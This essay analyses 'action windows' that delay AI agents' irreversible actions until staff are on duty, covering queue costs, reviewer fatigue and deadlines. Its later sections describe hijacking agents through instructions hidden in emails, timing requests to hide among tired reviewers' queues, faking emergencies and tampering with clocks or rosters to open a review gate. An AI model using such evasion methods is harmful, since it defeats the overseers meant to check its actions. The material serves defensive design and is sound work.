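An action window delays everything an agent tries to do outside it. A night's delay does almost no harm when the agent is deleting an old archive, but a late refund may leave a customer short of money, and a late security warning may break the law. To judge whether a window is worthwhile, an organisation needs to know how long the window will delay actions, what harm the delays will do, and how much harm its staff can prevent.

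### The average wait

Suppose an agent's consequential actions arrive evenly through the week. An action that arrives at a random moment in a closed period waits for half of that period on average. The share of actions that arrive in the period is its length divided by the 168 hours of the week. Multiplying the two and adding up all the closed periods gives

*average wait = sum of (length of each closed period)² ÷ (2 × 168).*

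An office open from nine to five, Monday to Friday, has four closed periods of 16 hours and one of 64 each week. If actions arrive at a constant rate, the average wait is the sum of the squares of these periods, 5,120, divided by twice the 168 hours in a week, or 15.2 hours. This average includes actions that arrive while the office is open and don't wait. Those that arrive while it is closed wait 20 hours on average.

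| Window | Hours open a week | Average wait, all actions | Average wait, actions arriving while closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, 9 to 5 | 40 | 15.2 hours | 20.0 hours |
| Monday to Thursday, 9 to 5 | 32 | 25.3 hours | 31.3 hours |
| Monday to Friday, 16 hours a day | 80 | 10.1 hours | 19.3 hours |
| Every day, 9 to 5 | 56 | 5.3 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Monday to Friday, 9 to 5, plus two hours from noon on Saturday and Sunday | 44 | 6.6 hours | 9.0 hours |

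Because the formula squares the length of each closed period, the weekend accounts for 80% of the waiting time but only half of the closed hours. An organisation that wants shorter waits should therefore staff the weekend before adding an evening shift. Opening for 16 hours each weekday doubles the staffed hours and cuts the average wait by a third, while opening for two hours on each weekend day cuts it by more than half, provided the staff can clear the queue in that time.

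These averages are probably too high for agents that people start by hand, since people mostly give them work during the day. Anthropic found that in early January 2026 only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, so most of this work ended soon after someone asked for it. If four fifths of an agent's actions arrive in open hours and the rest are spread evenly over the closed ones, the average wait falls to four hours. Agents that run on a schedule or serve customers at night come closer to acting evenly across all hours.

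Even four hours would be slow for many software teams. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of accepted code changes proposed by agents were merged within six minutes. Among those that received a review or comment, the median was 2.2 hours. But teams can usually reverse a code change, so a window for irreversible actions would not affect most of them.

### The queue on Monday morning

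While a window is closed, actions pile up. In the earlier example, an organisation's agents order 80 irreversible actions a day, so about 213 accumulate between Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. At two minutes each, one person needs about seven hours to review them. Another 27 arrive during the day, so a reviewer who took no breaks would finish at five o'clock.

The review load is manageable over the whole week, because 560 actions take less than 19 hours to review. If each review took six minutes, the total would be 56 hours, which is longer than one person's work week.

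Reviewers also need spare time during the day. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents, treats human approval as a staffing problem and applies a standard formula for queues. For one reviewer who is always on duty, with actions arriving at random and taking varying times to review, it reduces to

*average wait = (arrivals per hour ÷ reviews per hour) ÷ (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour).*

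If the reviewer can handle 30 actions an hour and 15 arrive, each action waits two minutes on average. With 27 arrivals an hour the average wait is 18 minutes, and with 29 it is nearly an hour. An organisation that staffs its review window for the average load can therefore still have long delays while the window is open.

A long queue also reduces the attention that the window is meant to secure. In Anthropic's permission trial, people caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, and about three quarters of Monday's queue comes after the first 50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this kind of decline. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 50 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, until they catch only one dangerous action in five. The reviewer would reach that low point after 90 actions,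 with more than half of Monday's queue left.

The simulation used 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 72% of the actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired. Turan assumed how quickly fatigue worsens a reviewer's performance instead of measuring it in people. The result therefore illustrates how more review could make a system less safe, but it doesn't establish how many reviews are too many.

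One remedy is to cap each reviewer's load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when the load exceeds the cap, the organisation should slow the flow of requests, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. It also suggests planting known-bad actions in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a cap limits only the reviewer's work, and the backlog can still grow indefinitely. If the organisation capped its one reviewer at 50 actions a working day, the reviewer would handle 250 of the week's 560, and the backlog would grow by 310 a week. To keep up, the organisation would need three reviewers, or less than half as many actions to review.

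### The break-even rule

The inequality for staffed hours treated the cost of waiting as a single figure. Dividing it by time gives a rule for each type of action. The agent should wait if

*chance of a harmful action × damage avoided by having people on hand > cost of delay per hour × hours of waiting.*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, having people on hand when it happens would avoid $50,000 of damage, and the wait is 20 hours. Waiting is worth $50 on average, or $2.50 per hour. The agent should wait if an hour's delay costs less than that, and otherwise go ahead. The table changes one figure at a time.

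| Change | Break-even cost of delay |
|---|---|
| None | $2.50 an hour |
| One action in 100 is harmful | $25 an hour |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | $0.25 an hour |
| People on hand avoid $5,000 of damage | $0.25 an hour |
| The action arrives at 17:00 on Friday and waits 64 hours | $0.78 an hour |
| The action arrives at 08:00 and waits one hour | $50 an hour |

An action that arrives shortly before opening should therefore nearly always wait. Whether the case for waiting is weaker on Friday evening depends on the type of harm. If a fault keeps doing damage until the staff return, acting on Friday is much more dangerous than acting an hour before they arrive. The damage avoided by waiting then grows with the length of the wait, which roughly offsets the longer delay.

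Waiting usually avoids much less than the total damage. If a harmful action costs $50,000 and reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's trial, waiting for review avoids $6,800 on average, and the break-even cost falls to 34 cents an hour. Quick recovery after the action could increase the damage avoided. Waiting avoids no damage if staff can neither recognise the mistake nor repair it.

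Few organisations know whether one action in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is harmful, and that uncertainty alone changes the answer tenfold. Starting with the cost of delay is often easier. Under every assumption in the table, an action that costs ten cents an hour to delay should wait, and one that costs $500 an hour should not. The organisation then needs careful estimates only for the actions in between.

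Reviewing an action also costs money. At $60 an hour, two minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this cost with the harm expected from one unreviewed action. In its model, reviewing every action is best when the expected harm is greater than the cost. When the harm is smaller, some review can still be worthwhile because errors spread into later actions. In one example, the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

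### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general argument for delaying irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, separately that year, developed the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that the owner could turn into farmland. An owner who preserves the forest now can still clear it later, but clearing it can't be undone. The chance of soon learning how valuable the forest is gives the owner an extra reason to wait.

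Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formal version, which in words is

*option value = expected value of choosing after learning − value of the best choice before learning.*

Before subtracting any losses from delay, the value of waiting to learn more is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the original choice. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

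Suppose an agent wants to delete an archive at night, which would save $1,000. There is a 1% chance that somebody still needs the archive, and deleting it would then cost $50,000. Deleting it immediately is worth $500 on average (1,000 − 0.01 × 50,000), so an agent that considered only deleting or keeping the archive would delete it. But if a colleague can say for certain in the morning whether anyone needs it, the organisation can delete it only if nobody does, which is worth $990 on average (0.99 × 1,000). The agent should therefore wait if the delay and the colleague's time cost less than $490.

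Fisher stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. A queue that releases every action at 9 a.m. without anyone reviewing them therefore has no option value. It can still reduce harm, because staff are there to respond once the actions start. An agent can also make the wait more useful by gathering information overnight, such as who last opened the archive and which programs still read it.

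The option value of waiting may be small compared with the uncertainty in the basic figures. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. An organisation deploying agents may likewise gain more from improving its estimates of harm than from refining its calculation of option value.

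### Ways to reduce the cost

An agent can prepare its work overnight and commit it in the morning. Suppose a job takes eight hours and only the last few minutes are irreversible. An agent that starts at 18:00 has everything ready by 02:00 and commits the result at 09:00, seven hours later than it could have without a window. If the whole job had to wait for the window, the agent would start at 09:00 and finish at 17:00, a delay of 15 hours.

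Good preparation also makes the morning's review quicker. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. The system can preview what an action would change before running it. It saves the exact request and runs it once somebody approves it. Running the preview again in the morning would show whether the underlying records had changed overnight.

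An agent can keep working while one action waits for approval. In Pan and Hou's system, it receives a reference number for the pending request and can move on to other tasks until the answer arrives. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps, the third needs approval, and only the last two depend on the third. If the agent starts at 18:00, pauses at the third step and gets approval at 09:00, it finishes at 17:00 the next day. If it does the five independent steps while it waits, it finishes at noon.

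*Sema Code* (2026) instead keeps the agent paused until a person decides. This is slower, but safer when nobody has worked out which steps are independent. An agent that kept working and treated a pending refund as done might tell the customer it was on its way before anyone had approved it.

The agent might also ask for the same refund again. Pan and Hou's system recognises repeated requests, but by default only for 24 hours. An organisation that closes for a 64-hour weekend would need a longer setting. Otherwise, if the agent repeated a Friday evening request on Sunday, the system could treat it as new.

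Standing permissions can keep routine actions out of the queue. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes letting a reviewer approve a pattern once, after which matching actions go ahead without further approval. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command, set of values or resource, and excluding higher-risk actions or asking for fresh confirmation at intervals. Paying the same rent to the same landlord each month might qualify, but permission to make any payment would remove oversight from every payment. If standing permissions covered half of the 80 daily actions, Monday's queue would fall to about 107 actions and take less than four hours.

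The cost of waiting also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer works through Monday's 213 actions in order of arrival, one that came in at 08:55 waits until about 16:00, however urgent it is. Delays cost less in total if the reviewer starts with the actions that have the highest cost of delay per minute of review. Suppose delaying a large payment costs $60 an hour and the payment takes ten minutes to review, while delaying a small one costs $20 an hour and it takes two minutes. Reviewing the large payment first delays the small one by ten minutes, which costs $3.33, while reviewing the small one first delays the large one by two minutes, which costs $2. The reviewer should also see the most dangerous actions early, before getting tired, even if they aren't urgent.

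Finally, the organisation should spread the releases through the day. If all 213 actions went out at nine and shared a fault, staff would face 213 mistakes at once. Releasing 30 an hour would let them notice a problem in the first few and stop the rest. But at that rate, with the 13:00 cut-off from the earlier example, which leaves staff time to find and repair faults, only 120 actions could go out on Monday and 600 in the week, barely enough to keep up with the 560 that arrive each week.

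### When delay is irreversible

Waiting can close off choices just as acting can. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay may avoid unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The break-even rule still works in such cases if it uses the total loss from waiting, because the loss per hour may be zero until a deadline and then very high.

Suppose a supplier offers a $2,000 discount that expires at midnight on Sunday, and an agent is ready to place the order on Friday evening. With the original figures, waiting until Monday avoids $50 of expected damage but loses the $2,000. If the agent waits only until Sunday evening, it keeps the discount and gives a manager two days to approve the order from a phone. If nobody answers by then, the agent should place the order. A window should therefore depend on each action's deadline as well as the time of day.

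Some legal deadlines are shorter than a weekend. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A manufacturer that learns of such an attack at 17:00 on Friday must send the warning by 17:00 on Saturday, 40 hours before a weekday window reopens at 09:00 on Monday.

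Organisations also have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities if it is likely to put people's rights at risk. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the rule, explains that the clock keeps running through weekends and public holidays. If an organisation discovers a breach at 17:00 on Friday, its staff return on Monday with only eight working hours left. The EU's data-protection board (EDPB, 2025) advises organisations with limited information to send an initial notice in time and complete it later. An agent could draft that notice at night for somebody on call to check and send.

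Refusing an action can also be irreversible. *SARC* gives an example of a system that refuses any purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager answers within ten minutes. Outside working hours, it would refuse every such order unless a manager was on call. A refusal does little harm when the order is for office furniture, but it could do a great deal of harm when the order is for a medicine that a hospital is running out of.

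*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for a person to approve each action, the organisation has to either let the system act without approval or not automate the task. At night, the time needed should include reaching the reviewer. If an alert allows 30 minutes for a decision, a two-minute review is easy to fit in by day but impossible if the reviewer is away until morning. Repairs and other protective actions need an exemption from waiting. Otherwise, an organisation could end up like Compound, which waited nine days to fix a fault while its losses grew.

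American health insurance shows how serious these delays can become. Doctors often need an insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In an American Medical Association survey, 95% of doctors said that this delays necessary care, 79% said that patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said that it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 8% said it had led to disability, permanent bodily damage or death.

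The AMA campaigns to reform prior authorization, and its survey counts doctors who reported harm, not the share of patients harmed. The figures also leave out any harm that the insurers' checks prevented. Still, they are a reason not to assume that waiting for approval is the safe choice in every case.

### Who bears the cost

The organisation that sets a window often doesn't pay for the delay. If it holds a $200 refund over the weekend, it keeps the money longer, while the customer may miss a bill and pay a $35 charge. By the organisation's own accounts the delay costs nothing, so the break-even rule would always favour waiting. Spread over 64 hours, the customer's charge is about 55 cents an hour, enough to favour acting sooner when the expected harm is small. The calculation should include costs to customers, patients and suppliers, who usually have no say in setting the window.

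People also tend to notice harm from delays less than harm from mistaken actions. A wrongly deleted database leads to an investigation, but hundreds of late refunds may produce only a few complaints. An organisation can correct for this by recording how long each action was delayed and what happened as a result, then reviewing those records alongside its incident reports.

Inside the organisation, much of the burden falls on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about code changes written by AI. Respondents were willing to review changes that were limited in scope and came with a clear reason, evidence of testing and someone accountable for them. When those were missing, reviewers had to do the explaining and checking themselves, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

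When an agent leaves an action for the morning, the team that runs it can save time by submitting a request without a clear explanation. The reviewer then spends six minutes working out what the action would do, instead of two minutes checking an explanation. Over a week of 560 actions, review takes 56 hours instead of 19. The gate could prevent this by returning any request that lacks an explanation, a preview of its effects or a named owner, so that the team that wants the action does the extra work.

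## How attackers exploit predictable hours

The calculations so far assume that a harmful action is equally likely at any hour. This is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can choose when to act. A window stops an attacker from using an agent to move money at three in the morning. It also lets the attacker predict when the organisation's own agents can't act and when its reviewers will be busiest.

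### How often attackers strike outside working hours

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), a warning from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports an increase in highly damaging attacks when offices are normally closed, including over that year's Fourth of July holiday. CISA has since archived the warning as possibly out of date.

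More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of data theft outside business hours. The company drew on 661 cases in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). Not all of these cases involved ransomware, so the 88% is based on fewer than 661.

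The percentages make the pattern look stronger than it is, because 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week. Per hour, attackers launched ransomware about 2.3 times as often outside business hours as during them, but stole data only about 1.2 times as often. They may care more about timing when they encrypt files because staff at work notice encryption immediately, whereas copying files is harder to notice.

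Another possible explanation is that some attackers work daytime hours in a different time zone. Staff may also stop some daytime attacks so early that Sophos never counts them as cases. The figures would then partly reflect a higher success rate for night attacks, which is also a reason to have someone on duty at night.

Semperis, another security company, reported that 52% of ransomware attacks in its 2025 survey fell on a weekend or holiday, although these make up only about 31% of days. But its press release describes the 52% as a share of organisations, not attacks. If each organisation had suffered two attacks on random days, about half would have had at least one on a weekend or holiday, so the figure might not reflect any preference for those days. The evidence on defenders is clearer. The survey covered 1,500 IT and security staff, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy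 professionals. Of the respondents with a security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions, 78% cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank while most of the people who could have stopped them were away. No AI agent was involved. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the theft to a group backed by North Korea.

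The hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers in Dhaka and used Swift, the network banks use to request transfers, to send false orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The orders were for payments to accounts at RCBC, a bank in Manila. The table is based on two sources. *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation* (Schofield, 2020), a US court opinion, sets out the facts as Bangladesh Bank alleged them, which the judge assumed to be true only to decide a motion. The other source is reporting by the Reuters journalists Das and Spicer, who drew on documents and interviews.

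| Local time | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 20:55 | Dhaka | Hackers start sending payment orders after most staff have gone home; it is 09:55 in New York |
| Friday 5 February, about 04:00 | Dhaka | The New York Fed asks about 12 of the orders, but nobody is there to answer |
| Friday, 10:30 | Dhaka | An official on weekend duty finds that the printer for Swift messages isn't working, assumes an ordinary fault and leaves at about 11:15 |
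| Friday evening | Manila | RCBC freezes two sets of accounts that are passing on the money, then releases them 45 minutes later |
| Saturday 6 February, about 12:30 | Dhaka | Staff print the messages and discover the theft, but the New York contacts they find work only on weekdays |
| Monday 8 February | Dhaka | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC to freeze the money, but it is a public holiday in Manila |
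| Tuesday 9 February, 09:11 | Manila | RCBC reconnects to Swift and receives the requests |
| Tuesday, 10:24 to 11:37 | Manila | RCBC staff move $58.1 million out of the accounts that first received it |
| Tuesday, 15:31 | Manila | RCBC freezes those accounts, which are now almost empty |

Dhaka's weekend is Friday and Saturday, New York's is Saturday and Sunday, and Manila had a holiday on Monday. All three offices were therefore never open on the same day from Friday to Monday. But the hackers needed the New York Fed to be open on Thursday to process the payments. They asked for nearly $1 billion, and the Fed paid out $101 million before its staff became suspicious. Of this, $20 million went to Sri Lanka but was returned because the hackers had made a spelling mistake. The other $81 million reached Manila.

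A rule that blocked Bangladesh Bank's payment orders outside Dhaka's office hours would have stopped every order the hackers sent that night, if it ran somewhere they couldn't reach. But they had been inside the bank's network for months and could have sent the orders at 16:55 instead, just before staff left for the weekend. A limit on volume, such as ten orders a day, would have been harder to avoid because it would have caught the attack at any hour. The bank normally sent the Fed fewer than two orders per working day, and that night the hackers sent 70, half of them corrected versions of orders that the Fed had rejected.

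The holiday in Manila also delayed the thieves by closing the bank that held most of the money. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, $22.7 million left one of the accounts on Friday afternoon, but the rest stayed at RCBC over the long weekend. When the bank reopened on Tuesday morning, more than two thirds of the stolen money was still in the accounts that had first received it. RCBC had 73 minutes between receiving requests to stop the transfers and the first large transfer, but staff processed the transfers before the requests.

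The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for about 250 account holders. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025), and a New York lawsuit over the money was still running in April 2026.

### What a window takes from an attacker

Banks already limit when payments can be sent to prevent this kind of theft. Swift requires its users to keep outgoing payments within the bounds of their normal business. According to a copy of the rule published by Securitm, one measure Swift suggests is restricting payments outside business hours, though it accepts that this doesn't suit banks that operate around the clock.

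Swift also sells a service, *Payment Controls*, that enforces such limits. A bank can receive an alert when a payment goes out at an unusual time, or have the payment held until one or two people release it. It can also hold only large payments outside business hours and let small ones through. The service runs inside Swift's network, separate from the bank's own systems, so hackers who controlled a bank's computers would still have to get past it.

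A window could limit a hijacked agent in the same way. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. In a later Semperis survey of 1,200 professionals, 44% of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited their AI systems, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. If someone hijacks an agent at three in the morning and tells it to pay a false invoice, a window that opens at nine gives defenders six hours to discover the attack before the payment can go out.

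An attempt to act outside hours can also serve as an alarm, but only if legitimate agents don't make such attempts. If agents send every request to the gate and the gate queues some of them, a request at 3 a.m. is routine. The system should therefore have separate commands for proposing an action and carrying it out. Agents could propose payments all night, but any attempt to carry one out would wake somebody. If a confused agent made such an attempt once a month and an attacker did so three times a year, one alarm in five would be real, which is easily enough to justify waking an engineer.

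An intruder can still run ransomware without going through the agent, or use a stolen database password to bypass the gate. The window should also restrict sending information out. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*, reports that almost half of victims lose data before they detect an intrusion. If a window covered payments and deletions but not outgoing messages, a hijacked agent could still send out the organisation's secrets overnight.

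### New weaknesses and how to counter them

An attacker who can't act at night may try to hide among the requests waiting when the window opens. Swift's rule warns that fraudulent messages can blend in with legitimate ones during business hours. At the New York Fed, the small team that processed payment requests could find up to 100 waiting in the morning. In an agent's backlog, the best place to hide a bad request is near the end, when the reviewer is tired. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, the attacker can put it there by submitting it shortly before the window opens.

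Review order should therefore depend on risk, with payments to new recipients near the top, and otherwise be random. In a Monday queue of 213 actions, a randomly placed request has about a 23% chance of being among the first 50 reviewed, when the reviewer is most alert. The limits on amounts and totals should apply at all hours. Staff should also handle cancellations and warnings before releasing anything from the queue, which might have saved most of the money at RCBC.

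Attackers can also claim an emergency or say that a suspicious action is expected. RCBC lifted its Friday freeze after the branch manager assured superiors that the transactions were legitimate, according to internal documents cited by Fortune (2016). Bangladesh Bank alleges that the order came from an executive who had recently stepped down as head of retail banking. Someone who had no part in the original request should decide on an exception, after calling the person who asked for it on a number already on file. The gate should check that the approver still has the authority to grant it. An exception should cover one named action and expire within an hour or so, because a general emergency login would give an attacker access to the whole system. Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)* notes that Swift added guidance on emergency accounts to its 2026 rules.

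Attackers can also make the gate treat a closed hour as an open one by changing its clock or adding a false shift to the roster. The gate can compare several independent clocks and, if they disagree, stay closed and raise an alarm. Two people should have to approve any change to the roster or the window's hours, and the change should take effect only after a delay, so that an intruder can't open the window and use it on the same night. An attacker with a stolen login could still check in as the engineer on duty, so the system should confirm the check-in by calling that engineer's own phone.

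Attackers may find it easier to hide a theft from the people on duty than to fake evidence that someone is on duty. The official in Dhaka was at work 13 hours after the theft began, but the hackers' malware had disabled the printer that would have revealed it. Staff should therefore treat missing reports as a warning. For example, a monitoring system could send a routine message every ten minutes and alert someone by another route if two in a row failed to arrive. An independent record also helps, such as the daily payment summary that Swift offers banks from its own records, which they can compare with theirs.

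Finally, an attacker can strike when repairs have to wait. Suppose an organisation's repair agent needs to replace a damaged database, but this counts as a consequential action and must wait for the permitted window. If an attacker damages the database at 17:05 on Friday, the organisation's own rule would delay the repair by almost 64 hours, until Monday morning. An on-call engineer should be able to authorise and supervise the repair sooner, but limiting the damage often can't wait even for that engineer.

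### How fast intruders spread

A window for irreversible actions restricts the organisation's agents but not an intruder, who can spread through a network within minutes. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

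The table compares these speeds with human response times, including the earlier figures for on-call staff. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes the case in which data theft began within four minutes. The 60-minute target comes from a rule of thumb in Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout*, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to fix it.

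| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest intruder reaches a second system | 27 seconds |
| Data theft begins in one intrusion | Within 4 minutes |
| On-call engineer sends a first message, by day | 4 to 5 minutes |
| On-call engineer sends a first message, overnight | Nearly twice as long |
| Average criminal intruder reaches a second system | 29 minutes |
| Target for fixing an intrusion | 60 minutes |
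| Intruder reaches the server that controls access to the network | 3.4 hours |
| Staff return on a weekday morning, if nobody is on call | Up to 16 hours |

Sophos's 3.4-hour figure refers to Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage logins. An intruder who broke in at 18:00 and took that long would control the system by about 21:24. An organisation with nobody on call would find out at 09:00 the next morning.

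The intruder's time is measured from the break-in, but the engineer's is measured from the alert. If the alert comes 20 minutes after the break-in, an average intruder will reach a second system nine minutes later. By day, the engineer would have about four minutes left to understand the problem and isolate the machine. At night, the intruder would already be moving to the second system by the time the engineer sent a first message. Software that isolates the machine as soon as the alert sounds would stop this intruder at either hour, but it would stop the 27-second intruder only if detection were almost immediate.

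### Why protective actions should not wait

An agent should therefore be free to take reversible protective actions at any hour. Disconnecting a computer, suspending a login or holding a payment stops the harm from growing without deleting anything. Wiping the infected computer might also stop the intruder, but it could destroy the only copy of a file and the evidence of how the intruder got in, so the agent should wait for a person to decide.

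Whether to act on a weak warning depends on what a mistake would cost. The agent should isolate a machine when

*chance of a real attack × harm prevented > chance of a false alarm × cost of isolating it by mistake.*

Suppose isolating a machine during a real attack would prevent $500,000 of damage. If losing a staff laptop overnight costs $200, the agent should isolate it even if the chance of a real attack is only 0.04%. For a payment server that costs $40,000 to lose overnight, the chance has to be at least 7.4%.

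This freedom also creates a weakness. An attacker who knows what makes the agent isolate a machine could imitate those signs on hundreds of machines, causing the agent to disconnect them and shut down the business. The attacker could do this to the most important systems without breaking into them. Each disconnection would be easy to reverse, but the outage could last all weekend if nobody was at work to do it.

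Limiting how many computers the agent can isolate on its own reduces this risk. In an organisation with 1,000 computers, the limit might be 20 an hour, so false signs could disconnect only 2% of them before a person became involved. But an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms and then begin the real attack. The agent should therefore wake somebody well before it reaches the limit, perhaps after the fifth computer, to decide whether to raise the limit or reconnect the computers.

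Essential systems need separate treatment. For a payment server, the agent could require warnings from two independent sources before disconnecting it, or block new connections while keeping existing ones open. Disconnecting a hospital system that doctors depend on could injure patients, and reconnecting it would not undo those injuries, so the disconnection should not count as reversible.

Automatic reconnection would shorten outages caused by false alarms, but an intruder could wait for it. Having an on-call engineer check machines and quickly reconnect them is safer. The exemption for protective actions therefore works best in organisations that already have somebody to call at night. In other organisations, a false alarm on Friday evening could keep a machine offline until Monday.

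### Whether published hours help attackers

A window protects an organisation only as well as staff can stop attacks in its worst hour, because that is the hour an attacker will look for. Suppose staff would stop 5% of attacks at night and 20% during the day. Restricting actions to a daytime window would cut the attacker's success rate from 95% to 80%. But if the Monday rush reduces the chance of being stopped to 5%, the attacker will choose Monday at nine and succeed 95% of the time, as they would have without the window.

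Keeping the hours secret would add little protection. Attackers can usually guess when an office is empty from its location and the local holidays. The hackers in the Bangladesh case needed only a calendar, and the New York Fed's website labelled its phone numbers as weekday-only. An intruder inside the network can also see when people log in. Organizations gain more by hiding what attackers can't easily guess, such as who is on duty, which limits trigger an alarm and when staff will test the controls.

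Published hours probably hinder attackers more than they help them, if the organisation controls the rush when the window opens and exempts protective actions. Attackers already prefer the hours when defenders are away, and a window prevents them from using the agent then. Without the two safeguards, published hours could easily help attackers more than they hinder them, because attackers would face a tired reviewer in the morning and a defender who can't act at night.

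This judgement is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The surveys of hijacked AI systems don't record what time the attacks happened, and the ransomware figures describe intruders who mostly used their own tools. There is also little public information on how often attackers tamper with clocks and rosters or trigger automatic defences to cause an outage. The most useful evidence would come from comparing both failed and successful attacks at similar organisations with and without windows. Organisations could begin by having their own security testers attack an agent at random hours, including the first hour after opening, and recording how often someone stops them.
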